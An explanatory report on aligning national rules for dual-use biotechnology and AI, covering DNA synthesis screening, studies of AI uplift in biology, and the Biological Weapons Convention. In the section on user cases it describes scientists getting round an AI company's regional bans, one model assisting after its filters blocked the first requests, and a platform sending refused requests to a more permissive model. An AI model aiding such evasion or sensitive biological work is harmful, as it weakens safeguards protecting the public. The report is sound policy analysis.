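# Aligning international safety frameworks for dual-use biotechnology and AI

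## What are dual-use biotechnology and AI, and what would aligning their rules mean?

Dual-use technologies have peaceful uses but could also be used to cause harm. Biotechnology, the use of living organisms and their molecules in medicine, farming and industry, is a long-standing example because the laboratory methods used to make a vaccine overlap with those that would produce the disease agent itself. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a more recent example, as AI models have become useful to biologists. Each country writes its own rules for these technologies, often with separate rules for biology and AI. But synthetic DNA, software and infections cross borders, so how well one country's safeguards work depends partly on what other countries do. Attempts to close the gaps between countries' rules are usually called harmonisation, which means making the rules the same or compatible.

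The World Health Organization (WHO), in its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022), applies the term dual-use to knowledge, methods, products and technologies that come from legitimate research but could be used to cause harm. One of its case studies shows how hard it can be to weigh the benefits of such research against the risks. In 2005 scientists from four US institutions reconstructed the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. They argued that another influenza pandemic was likely, that the old virus could help them understand new ones, and that the work could identify targets for drugs. Critics replied that the published article could serve as a blueprint for a weapon, and that researchers could have prepared for pandemics by studying other influenza viruses. The US government's biosecurity advisory board reviewed the article and voted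 unanimously in favour of publication. Researchers later worked on drugs against one of the parts of the virus that the study had highlighted. WHO does not take a side, and observes that different parties will weigh the benefits and risks differently.

In a newer case, from 2025, researchers used Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes rather than ordinary text, to design working bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Some of the designs differed so much from known viruses that they would qualify as a new species, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a field guide from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank that favours mandatory screening of DNA orders. Bacteriophages do not infect people, and doctors have long tried them as treatments for bacterial infections, but the same method could in principle be used to design harmful viruses.

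### How DNA is ordered and made

A laboratory that wants a particular piece of DNA no longer has to extract it from an organism. A scientist can send the sequence to a supplier, which builds the molecule by chemical or enzymatic methods, checks its quality and ships it. Researchers use such DNA in cancer treatments, tests of medicines and many other applications. It has also become cheap. IFP estimates that the DNA for one viral genome, which cost $300,000 in 2002, would now cost less than $1,000. Long, accurate pieces are still difficult to make, so the market is fairly concentrated. IFP counts roughly 200 companies worldwide that sell gene-length DNA, with 33% in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union.

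Many suppliers practise synthesis screening, which means checking an order, and the customer who placed it, before filling it. Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, describes the routine in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The supplier compares the order with sequences associated with pathogens, toxins and other hazards. If it finds a sequence of concern (a stretch of DNA or RNA that contributes to the harm done by a pathogen or toxin), it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the product.

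A benchtop synthesiser changes this arrangement because it makes DNA in the user's own laboratory. IFP describes it as plainly dual-use because the same machine can produce segments of a DNA vaccine or of a disease-causing virus. Drawing on more than 30 interviews with experts, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, warned that these machines could move DNA production away from central suppliers and so weaken the checks those suppliers carry out (NTI, 2023).

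### Two kinds of AI model

A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, handles many kinds of tasks, including ones in biology. A student can ask it in ordinary language to explain a paper or suggest why an experiment failed. A biological AI tool, such as Evo 2, is narrower. It learns from biological data, like DNA or protein sequences, and predicts or designs biological molecules. Its user needs to know what to ask for and how to judge the result.

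A general-purpose model could let more people do work that specialists already do, while a biological AI tool could extend what specialists can design. The international group of experts behind NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* has separate working groups for biological design tools and for risk assessment in general. But the two kinds of AI are becoming harder to separate. The forum's survey of the field in spring 2026 found that coding agents, general-purpose systems that write and run programs with little supervision, had matured in ways that lower the barriers to computational biology. Someone who could not operate a specialised tool may be able to ask an agent to do it.

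Discussions of both kinds of model focus on uplift, which is how much an AI system adds to what a person could already do with other resources. A chatbot that repeats a textbook gives little uplift to someone who owns the book, but a chatbot may give a good deal to someone who cannot follow the book and needs an answer to a specific question. Measuring uplift therefore requires a comparison group, and the result depends on who the users are.

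Regulators also have to ask who controls the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the product. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters. Scientists value such models because they can inspect them and adapt them to their own data, but the developer cannot recall downloaded copies, and users may be able to remove the safeguards.

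### The path from an idea to a physical agent

Someone who knows about a pathogen still has to go through several stages to possess it, and a different kind of rule applies to each stage.

| Stage | What it involves, in general terms | Rules that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Learning the relevant science | AI model safeguards; review of sensitive research before publication |
| Design | Choosing or altering a sequence on a computer | AI model safeguards; limits on access to biological AI tools |
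| Synthesis | Turning the digital sequence into DNA or RNA | Synthesis screening, including controls on benchtop synthesisers |
| Laboratory work | Producing an agent from the material | Laboratory and research oversight |
| Release | Exposing people, animals or plants | Weapons treaties and the criminal laws that carry them out |

Transfer controls are national rules on exporting sensitive materials, equipment, software and knowledge. They do not belong to a single row because they apply whenever one of these things crosses a border. The treaties cover making and keeping weapons as well as using them, so they also apply to earlier stages of the path. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans biological and toxin weapons and has no inspectorate. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections by the Organisation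 for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

Specialists disagree more about where a rule does the most good than about the stages. IFP and research partners assessed more than 200 possible points of intervention, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising as synthetic DNA. IFP reasons that almost every way of engineering a dangerous pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and that a supplier can tell from an order both who the customer is and what they want. A pipette order provides no comparable information. This argument applies to engineered pathogens, but protecting existing samples from theft depends on the laboratories that store them.

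AI developers, DNA companies, university committees, customs officers and diplomats each run a different one of these checks. Hanfling and Tewell, in the German Marshall Fund's *Operational Biosecurity Diplomacy* (2026), argue that the institutions concerned with biological risk developed separately and with different aims, and that this division increasingly hinders practical cooperation. Alignment can therefore take place between countries or within one. Countries may try to make their screening rules consistent with one another's, and a single country may try to make its AI rules fit its screening rules, so that DNA suppliers recognise the hazards that AI developers test for.

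### Safety, security and the force of a rule

Safety means preventing accidents, and security means preventing misuse. In WHO's glossary, biosafety covers the measures that prevent unintentional exposure to biological agents or their inadvertent release, while biosecurity covers protection against unauthorised access, theft, misuse and deliberate diversion. The 1918 influenza project involved both. For safety, a single scientist did the reconstruction in a high-containment laboratory, took an antiviral drug every day and knew that he would go into quarantine if he caught the virus. For security, the journal *Science* asked the researchers to discuss their results with federal officials before publication. The two aims can conflict, because laboratories learn from accidents that others report openly, but an open report may also expose a weakness. The terms are looser in AI, where a "safety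 framework" commonly deals with deliberate misuse as well as malfunction.

Rules also differ in what happens to someone who ignores them. Binding law applies to everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it. A treaty binds the states that join it, and those states then need national laws to bind companies and individuals.

A funding condition binds only those who accept the funding. The United States issued such a policy on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years. The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, and a later administration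 could revise it without asking Congress.

Standards are formally weaker, but they gain force when a law, a funder or a contract requires compliance. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a non-governmental body, and *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes its standards as private. Its 2024 standard on synthetic genes, ISO 20688-2, calls for producers to use a sequence-screening mechanism. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes this as the first globally negotiated technical standard for screening synthesis orders, and adds that no country is obliged to adopt it.

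The last category is voluntary pledges. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have promised one another to screen orders. Gammack calls this largely an honour system and points out that a supplier that skips the checks may win the order. The incentive he describes is real, though his company would gain from a rule that imposed the same expense on its competitors.

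A rule's legal force in its own country is a poor guide to its influence abroad. IFP spoke to a supplier in Germany that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that US conditions for market access may spread screening to other countries without a treaty, though the German case is a single anecdote and doesn't show how common this effect is.

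### Four meanings of alignment

No binding global standard requires every supplier to apply the same checks. As a result, how closely an order is checked can depend less on its risk than on the supplier and the country where the customer places it, according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026). Almost everyone who writes about the problem wants more alignment, but the word can mean at least four different things. To separate them, suppose a company in country A makes synthetic DNA, and A's authorities have issued a certificate for its screening. A university in country B wants to buy from the company, and B's law allows purchases only from suppliers with certified screening. What should B do with A's certificate?

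Under identical rules, the certificate has the same legal meaning in both countries and B can accept it. But B gives up its own definition of a sequence of concern, its own record-keeping requirements, and the freedom to change either alone. The new US policy calls for a review at least every four years, so a partner would have to adopt any resulting changes to keep its rules identical. Enforcement could still differ, since A might inspect its suppliers every year and B might never do so.

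A common minimum is less demanding, because the two countries agree only on basic requirements and each may set stricter ones. A's certificate then proves that the company meets the minimum, and B can ask for further checks if its own law is stricter. States that already screen would change little, whereas a state with no rules would need to create and fund a regulator. There are already signs of such a minimum. Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026), in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, found five practices common to guidance from 2024 and 2025, including an identity check on every customer and closer scrutiny of orders that contain sequences of concern. They also found that suppliers trying to follow the guidance still face ambiguity about how much checking is enough.

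With mutual recognition, the rules can stay different. B accepts a check made under A's rules because it judges the result good enough, and A does the same in return. B has to trust A's inspectors and have some way of withdrawing that trust. It will also want to know what evidence supports the certificate. Under the earlier US framework, NTI notes, suppliers largely attested to their own compliance; under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will test suppliers and screening tools directly. A country that tests its suppliers has reason to hesitate before accepting a certificate based on a company's word. Recognition also requires that foreign buyers be able to see who holds a certificate, yet IFP advises against public lists of the suppliers that screen, because such a list also identifies those that do not.

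States can share definitions and tests while each decides for itself how to act on a result. If A and B agree on what counts as a sequence of concern and on how to test a screening tool, officials in B can interpret the result on the certificate even if B sets a different pass mark. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* compares the British guidance of October 2024 with the US definition then in use, and finds that only the British text mentions virulence, the severity of the disease an agent causes. The difference may be small, since virulence overlaps with the ability to cause disease, which both texts cover. But two reviewers working from different wording can classify the same order differently. Agreeing on definitions and tests restricts a state's legal freedom only a little, though it requires governments to exchange information about hazards and test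 methods, which some of them will regard as sensitive.

In practice the four overlap, and the others depend heavily on shared tests, because B can hardly recognise A's checks, or verify that A meets a minimum, without an agreed way of measuring them. Parts of the field lack one. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) states that no international standard exists for weighing the risks of dual-use research against its benefits. For AI, RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* summarises a 2025 workshop in Paris where about 25 experts supported "if-then" rules, in which a measured capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability) triggers a response agreed in advance. They also called for international standards, including unified safety frameworks. The summary also notes that scientists and policymakers do not fully understand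 how capable the leading models are in biology.

The certificate case also fits AI imperfectly. B can inspect a foreign supplier's papers before a university buys its DNA, and can stop the parcel if the papers are not in order. But when a developer in A publishes an open-weight model, people in B can download it the same day, and there may be no sale at which to ask for a certificate.

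## How much do gaps between countries' rules add to the danger?

The case for aligning national rules depends on two claims. The first is that AI makes it easier to produce a biological weapon. The second is that differences between countries' rules leave this added risk uncontrolled, because someone stopped in a strict country can get what they need from a lax one. Either claim could be true without the other. If AI helped attackers but every country had equally weak safeguards, making the rules identical would achieve nothing. Differences between rules would also matter less than they seem to if nobody could use the material without years of laboratory training. Researchers have tested the first claim in experiments, but the evidence for the second is mostly counts of companies and reasoning about what a buyer might do.

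### What novices gain

Novices do much better on computer-based biology tests when they can use AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared novices who could use large language models (LLMs, the general-purpose models behind chatbots) with novices who had only the internet. Scale Labs, which ran the study with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and university researchers, reports that the novices with LLMs consistently beat the internet group and outscored trained experts on several benchmarks. But these tests don't cover lab work, where an untrained person has to handle equipment and notice when something has gone wrong.

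Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the advantage carries over to a laboratory. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Three of the tasks formed a core series modeled on how scientists build a virus from a known genetic sequence. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. Neither group received instruction in the tasks. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

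Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference well within the range of chance. The AI group did somewhat better on individual parts. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

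Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also ran an unplanned analysis that pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from a drop of about a quarter in the success rate to more than a doubling, though the estimated probability of some benefit was about 86%.

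The trial was too small to settle the question. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the sequence. At the completion rate they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is evidence against a very large effect in 2025, but it does not show that AI made no difference.

The records of what participants asked help explain the modest effect. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices lack the knowledge to recognise a bad answer or ask the right follow-up question. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells.

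A real attempt would be harder in some ways, since the trial supplied a working laboratory and treated the tasks separately. It might also be easier in others, because newer models make fewer mistakes and users are getting better at questioning them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. No randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published, so the best experiment on novices tested models that are now more than a year old. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the company's 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research. The company no longer gives that assurance for its current models.

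### What specialists gain

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, objects that novices are the wrong people to study, because experts will benefit from AI earlier and matter more to the risk. It seems right that experts would benefit earlier, since a trained biologist could catch many of the errors that misled Hong's participants. But there are far fewer trained biologists than novices, and no laboratory trial can measure how many of those biologists would want to cause harm.

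The AI-designed bacteriophages described earlier are the clearest case of specialists gaining a new ability. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, published in *Science* in August 2026, King, Driscoll and Li used AI models to generate complete virus genomes and then tested the most promising ones in bacteria. According to CAS, a scientific information service, the team synthesised nearly 300 designs and obtained 16 working viruses. A mixture of these viruses could suppress bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus used as the template, while a comparable mixture of natural viruses could not.

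All 16 infect bacteria and keep the narrow host range of the virus the team based them on. The study doesn't show that the method would work for a virus that infects people. It also doesn't show what a novice could do, since specialists chose the design criteria and did the testing. Every design also had to be made into physical DNA before testing, so a supplier's check would still come between design and testing.

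An October 2025 study in *Science* found that screening software missed some AI-redesigned protein sequences in computer-based tests, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies issued fixes before the study came out.

Automation could also reduce the need for hands-on skill, which was the main obstacle in Hong's trial. The same article reports that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and reduced the cost of making a benchmark protein from $698 to $422 per gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running, and improving a well-understood reaction is very different from producing a pathogen.

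### What users have tried to do

Anthropic's report is one of the few public sources on what people try to do with AI, as opposed to what experiments show they can do. It describes five cases of worrying biological research by users of its Claude models, three on viruses and two on venoms or toxins. The users were working scientists, several of them in state-supported programmes, who had got round the company's ban on use from their regions. Every project had a plausible medical purpose. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and says it does not assert that the scientists intended harm.

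The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* overstates what happened in the cases. In one virus case, the safety filters blocked the initial requests, but Claude later gave editorial help on the same research. In another, the filters limited the user to Anthropic's weakest models, whose help the company judged mainly clerical. In the remaining three, the filters let most or all of the work through, including a complete grant application that one of the company's strongest models drafted in about an hour. Anthropic says this was by design in the two toxin cases, because its filters are meant to keep novices from obtaining known weapons and cannot reliably detect a specialist's intentions.

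These cases show that scientists in sensitive fields want the models enough to evade restrictions, but not how much the models helped, since nobody knows what the scientists would have achieved without them. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company has a commercial interest in its conclusion that developers should offer advanced biological abilities through programmes for trusted users, since it could sell such a service.

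The claim that AI raises the risk has some support, which is stronger for specialists than for novices. Whether differences between countries' rules leave that risk unchecked depends largely on the companies that make DNA.

### Where DNA suppliers are and how many screen

The number of suppliers depends on how "supplier" is defined. IFP's count of roughly 200, given earlier, includes only companies that sell gene-length DNA. IBBIS, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science in Geneva, maps more than 700 companies across 81 countries, including resellers and makers of benchtop synthesisers.

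ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, puts China's share of the world's DNA suppliers at about 34%, close to IFP's 33%. The two figures may well come from the same data, though this is unconfirmed. If so, the 34% refers only to sellers of gene-length DNA, not to all suppliers. Namdeo and Ameneiros (2026), in *India's DNA synthesis landscape*, rank India third in the world by number of domestic suppliers and find that it has no dedicated rules for making or selling synthetic DNA.

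Estimates of how many suppliers screen are much weaker. ChinaTalk says that firms with roughly 80% of global capacity already screen voluntarily. Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (2009) reported a similar figure when five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and together claimed about 80% of the world's capacity. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from a US research consortium, also attributed an 80% figure to the industry group but added that the true percentages were unknown. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from a US think tank, refers only to a majority of capacity. The 80% figure is best treated as the industry's own claim, because it would be surprising if the share had stayed the same for 17 years while the market grew and the consortium's membership changed.

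Capacity is also different from the number of companies. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* reports, using IBBIS data, that only a small fraction of the 700-plus suppliers have publicly identifiable screening. This could be consistent with the 80% figure because a few large companies could hold most of the capacity, and some suppliers may screen without advertising it. But a buyer looking for a lax supplier cares about how many such companies exist, however little they sell.

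These figures are weak evidence about differences between countries. ChinaTalk notes that neither the United States nor China requires every supplier to screen, and the new US policy binds only federally funded buyers. A buyer in either country might therefore find a domestic supplier that doesn't screen. IBBIS says more than 500 of the companies on its map need to screen orders to be sure of complying with local policy. If only a small fraction can be seen to do so, part of the problem may be how countries apply their existing rules, though some of those policies may be only guidance.

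National borders will matter more once some countries require screening and others do not. By IFP's count, the United States and the European Union together have 36% of gene-length suppliers, or 69% with China included. IFP's modelling suggests that screening achieves very little at low coverage, improves quickly above 50–60%, and becomes a serious barrier at about 70–80%. By that reasoning, US and EU laws alone would not be enough. Even if every supplier in the United States, the European Union and China complied, coverage would fall short of IFP's target of more than 80% unless suppliers elsewhere also screened, as some already do voluntarily.

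### Has anyone exploited a weaker country?

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a buyer being refused dangerous DNA in one country and then obtaining it in another with weaker rules. IFP says that nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. The lack of known cases is only limited reassurance, because a supplier that neither screens nor keeps records would have no reason to notice a dangerous order, and investigators might be unable to trace the DNA afterwards.

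The available evidence comes from tests. IFP says its team received a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome at a shared office without anyone asking questions. The fragment was not a whole virus, but the supplier missed a chance to check. IFP also cites a 2025 study which suggested that many suppliers had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Specialists disputed the study's methods, but IFP says several unpublished studies, carried out with industry and government involvement, support the general finding. This evidence shows that determined buyers can find suppliers with weak screening, but not that screening is weaker in some countries than in others.

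The closest thing to a documented case comes from AI. One of Anthropic's five cases involved a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to several models in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. When the platform's developers found that Claude refused sensitive requests, they sent those requests to a competitor's more permissive model. The argument about DNA predicts this kind of move to a less strict provider. But the gap was between two companies' safeguards, and Anthropic does not say whether national law contributed to it.

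National differences may still shape what such a middleman can find. ChinaTalk claims that Chinese models match leading Western ones on tests of dual-use biology but have much less effective safeguards, and that China's developers rely more on open-weight releases. If so, stricter rules for American developers would do little to stop someone willing to use a Chinese model. The same applies to any country that restricts its own models while others publish comparable ones.

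How much these gaps matter also depends on who the potential attacker is. An individual or small group has to buy DNA from a company, and could benefit from a supplier abroad with weak screening. A government can make its own DNA or order its companies to cooperate. As the Hindustan Times article points out, screening commercial orders cannot reveal a secret state programme. This weakens the case for common screening rules based on Anthropic's cases, since several of the users in them worked for state-supported programmes.

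### A calculation with five orders

A simple calculation can show which assumptions matter, even without data on real buyers. If 80% of suppliers screen orders and each of those catches 90% of dangerous ones, the chance of catching a dangerous order sent to a randomly chosen supplier is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, or 72%. If a buyer places five such orders independently, the chance of catching all five is 0.72⁵, or about 19%, so at least one gets through about 81% of the time.

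Both inputs are adapted from IFP's targets for 2030 and are not measurements. The second is a loose adaptation, because IFP wants 90% of suppliers to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests, which is not the same as each supplier catching 90% of orders. The calculation also assumes that a buyer is equally likely to choose any supplier, that one successful order is enough, and that a refusal has no further consequences.

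Shared reports would change the last assumption. Suppose the buyer places the orders one after another, and suppliers that screen tell each other about every refusal and then reject that buyer. The buyer can still succeed with the 20% that don't screen, so at least one order passes about 71% of the time. If a report instead led the authorities to stop the buyer before the next order, only the first order would matter, and the buyer would succeed 28% of the time. If only half of all refusals led the authorities to stop the buyer in time, the figure would be about 43%.

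| Assumptions | Chance that at least one of five orders passes |
|---|---|
| 80% of suppliers screen and catch 90% of dangerous orders; no shared reports | 81% |
| 80% screen and catch every dangerous order; no shared reports | 67% |
| All suppliers screen and catch 90%; no shared reports | 41% |
| 80% screen, catch 90% and share refusals with one another | 71% |
| 80% screen and catch 90%; every refusal leads the authorities to stop the buyer | 28% |
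| All suppliers screen, catch 90% and share refusals with one another | 10% |

With these inputs, getting the remaining suppliers to screen reduces the danger more than perfecting the screening software. Sharing reports achieves little while a fifth of suppliers ignore them, but a great deal once everyone takes part. This is probably the best argument for international alignment, although those suppliers could just as well be careless companies in a strict country as ordinary ones in a lax country.

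Some of the assumptions overstate the buyer's chance of success and others understate it. A buyer who needed several different pieces of DNA would have to succeed more than once. Suppliers that use the same screening software may also share its errors, so a sequence that one misses is likely to get past the others. And a buyer who knew which companies did not screen would not need to choose at random.

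IFP and ChinaTalk disagree about how much a remaining gap matters. ChinaTalk argues that a single poorly regulated supplier can defeat the system for everyone. IFP replies that this overlooks deterrence and monitoring, and compares screening to LoJack, a tracking device hidden in cars. Fewer than 2% of cars carried LoJack in the American cities that introduced it, but car theft still fell sharply because thieves couldn't tell which cars had it and police could follow the signal. Similarly, a buyer who can't tell which suppliers screen has to consider that any order might start an investigation.

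The comparison supports IFP's point that incomplete coverage can still be useful, but probably overstates how useful. A city benefits from any drop in car thefts, whereas a single successful order could do enormous harm. LoJack also worked because local police acted on the signal. If a supplier in one country refuses an order, any report it makes may never reach the police or suppliers in the country where the buyer tries next.

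Even a report that reaches the right people may not stop someone who can return under a new identity. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform in its first case, it shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was using accounts registered to new identities. A warning about a DNA buyer would fail in the same way if the next supplier did not check the buyer's identity.

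## What does the Biological Weapons Convention require, and can it be strengthened?

Screening DNA orders does little to constrain a government that can make its own DNA. The main rule for governments is the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and now has 189 parties. The scope of its ban needs no strengthening, because it already covers weapons that nobody had imagined in 1972. However, nobody checks whether the parties obey it. They have argued about this for more than thirty years, and the latest negotiations to fix it have five days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026.

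### What the ban covers

Under Article I, each party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The ban also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

This way of defining the ban is called the general-purpose criterion. Richard Guthrie's *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) explains that the treaty bans everything it covers unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A vaccine laboratory may keep a small culture of a dangerous bacterium to test its product, but it would have no peaceful explanation for growing the bacterium by the tonne.

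Because the ban doesn't depend on a list, nobody has to amend it when scientists discover or create a new pathogen. But a lawful culture and a banned one can look the same. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) recommends keeping the definition, which it considers robust to new technology. It identifies the treaty's critical weakness as the difficulty of proving malicious intent and the resulting lack of verification.

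Article I does not mention the use of biological weapons, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned. In 1996, the parties agreed that any use would also violate the convention. The ban protects animals and crops as well as people. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that efforts to strengthen the treaty should be equally broad, covering threats to agriculture and materiel as well as those that AI makes possible.

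### Would it cover an AI-designed virus, or the AI model itself?

The Biological Weapons Convention clearly covers AI-designed pathogens. Article I applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production", and in 2006 the parties confirmed that this includes artificially created or altered agents and their components. It therefore makes no legal difference whether a scientist or an AI model generated the sequence. The convention also covers the AI-designed bacteriophages described earlier, but they are lawful because they have a peaceful purpose.

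It is harder to say whether the treaty covers a design file on a computer or the model that produced it. The parties have never ruled on either, and the treaty's wording supports arguments both ways.

One argument for including them rests on the word "develop". Development begins before anyone has made a physical agent, so a state that designs pathogens for a weapon arguably violates the convention even if it never synthesises them. The parties also agreed in 2006 that Article I applies to developments in any relevant field of science, not only the life sciences. Article III supports the same reading, since it forbids a party to help another state "in any way" to make a biological weapon, and handing over a working design would be an obvious form of help.

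The argument against begins with the fact that Article I lists physical things. A file cannot infect anyone, and a limit on "quantities" means little for something that anyone can copy freely. Equipment counts only if someone designed it to use an agent for hostile purposes, which isn't true of a model trained to predict protein shapes. Article X, on peaceful cooperation, covers "scientific and technological information" as well as equipment and materials. Article I contains no such phrase, though the drafters could have included one. They also left research off the list of banned activities, so a government could claim that designing an agent on a computer is only research.

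The two sides are easier to reconcile if the ban applies to what a state does rather than to the files it holds. A state that used a model in a weapons programme would breach Article I by running the programme, and the model and its outputs would be evidence of the breach. If a company published an open-weight model for drug discovery, its government would not violate Article I, however badly someone later misused the model. Article I therefore has little bearing on the risks from freely available models, and any duty to control those models would have to come from Article IV.

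### National laws, complaints and assistance

Article IV requires each party to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory and anywhere else under its control. This duty could include regulating AI models that would seriously help with weapons development. But each government chooses its own "necessary measures", so parties with very different laws can all claim to comply.

The current negotiations are unlikely to change this. The BWC's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) recommends that parties take national measures against the misuse of biology arising from "emerging and converging technologies", and that they take their national circumstances into account. That may be the only wording every government would accept, but it gives them no common standard for AI.

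Article V provides for consultation when one party suspects another of violating the convention. Cuba called a formal consultative meeting in 1997 over its allegation that an American aircraft had released a crop pest. Russia called another in 2022 over laboratories in Ukraine that had received US support. The parties did not agree on a finding at either meeting.

Article VI allows a party to complain to the UN Security Council, which can investigate. Russia used this procedure for the first time in October 2022, again over the Ukrainian laboratories. Only Russia and China voted for its proposed investigation. The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. Even a well-founded complaint could fail, because each of the five permanent members can veto an investigation of itself or an ally.

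Article VII provides for assistance to a party that requests it, if the Security Council decides that a violation has exposed that party to danger. No state has invoked it. Help could come too late, because an epidemic could spread widely before the Council agreed that it was deliberate. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the United States paid for work on how to put the article into practice, including a workshop in May 2026 and a tabletop exercise in July.

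### Why there are no inspectors

The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972, then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk. Officials blamed contaminated meat, but investigators later mapped where the victims had been and found the cases lay in a line downwind of a military plant, as the Hindustan Times recounts. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

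Supporters of inspection concluded from the Soviet case that a promise without checks was worth little. But sceptics could argue that inspectors might have found nothing clearly illegal, because much of the work had taken place in an organisation that made civilian medicines and vaccines.

In 1991 the parties asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether verification was technically possible. The experts examined 21 measures, some carried out on site and others from a distance. They reported in 1993 that no single measure would be enough, but that combinations could increase confidence. More recent proposals build on that study. The International Science Council's *Strengthening Compliance and Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) combines on-site and off-site measures with newer tools, such as AI analysis of satellite images. It also proposes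 looking for signs of weapons work in sources such as medical and environmental data, instead of relying only on lists of known pathogens.

After VEREX, the parties set up an Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty. Talks began in 1995, and by spring 2001 the chairman had produced a draft of about 210 pages. Under the draft, states would have declared their most relevant facilities, such as vaccine plants and biodefence laboratories. A new international organisation would have visited a random selection of these sites and could have investigated suspected violations.

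On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that changes to the text would not win its support. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not help verify compliance, would do little to deter cheats, and would put American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. The government also feared that it would weaken export controls. Inspections can be both too weak and too intrusive, because if a state can do its weapons work at an undeclared site, visits to declared sites burden honest states without exposing the violation.

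Supporters of the draft replied that it was meant to make cheating harder and riskier, not to guarantee detection. Under the draft, a state would have to keep its declarations consistent and could face an investigation if it did not. Supporters also pointed out that the draft let a host limit what visitors saw, and that chemical companies already accepted inspections under the CWC. Some added that American negotiators had pressed for weaker visits and were now complaining about the result.

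Neither side could prove its case without trying the protocol. The reply about secrecy seems fairly strong because the draft gave hosts real protections. The reply about detection is weaker because deterrence still depends on some chance of finding the hidden site, and nobody had shown how large that chance would be.

At the review conference in December 2001, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the parties suspended the conference for a year. The mandate still formally exists, since the parties stated in 2022 that their new talks would not replace it. But in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) writes that discussion of verification has largely stagnated since 2001. He adds that some specialists increasingly believe true verification may be impossible because biotechnology is dual-use.

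### What the parties report about themselves

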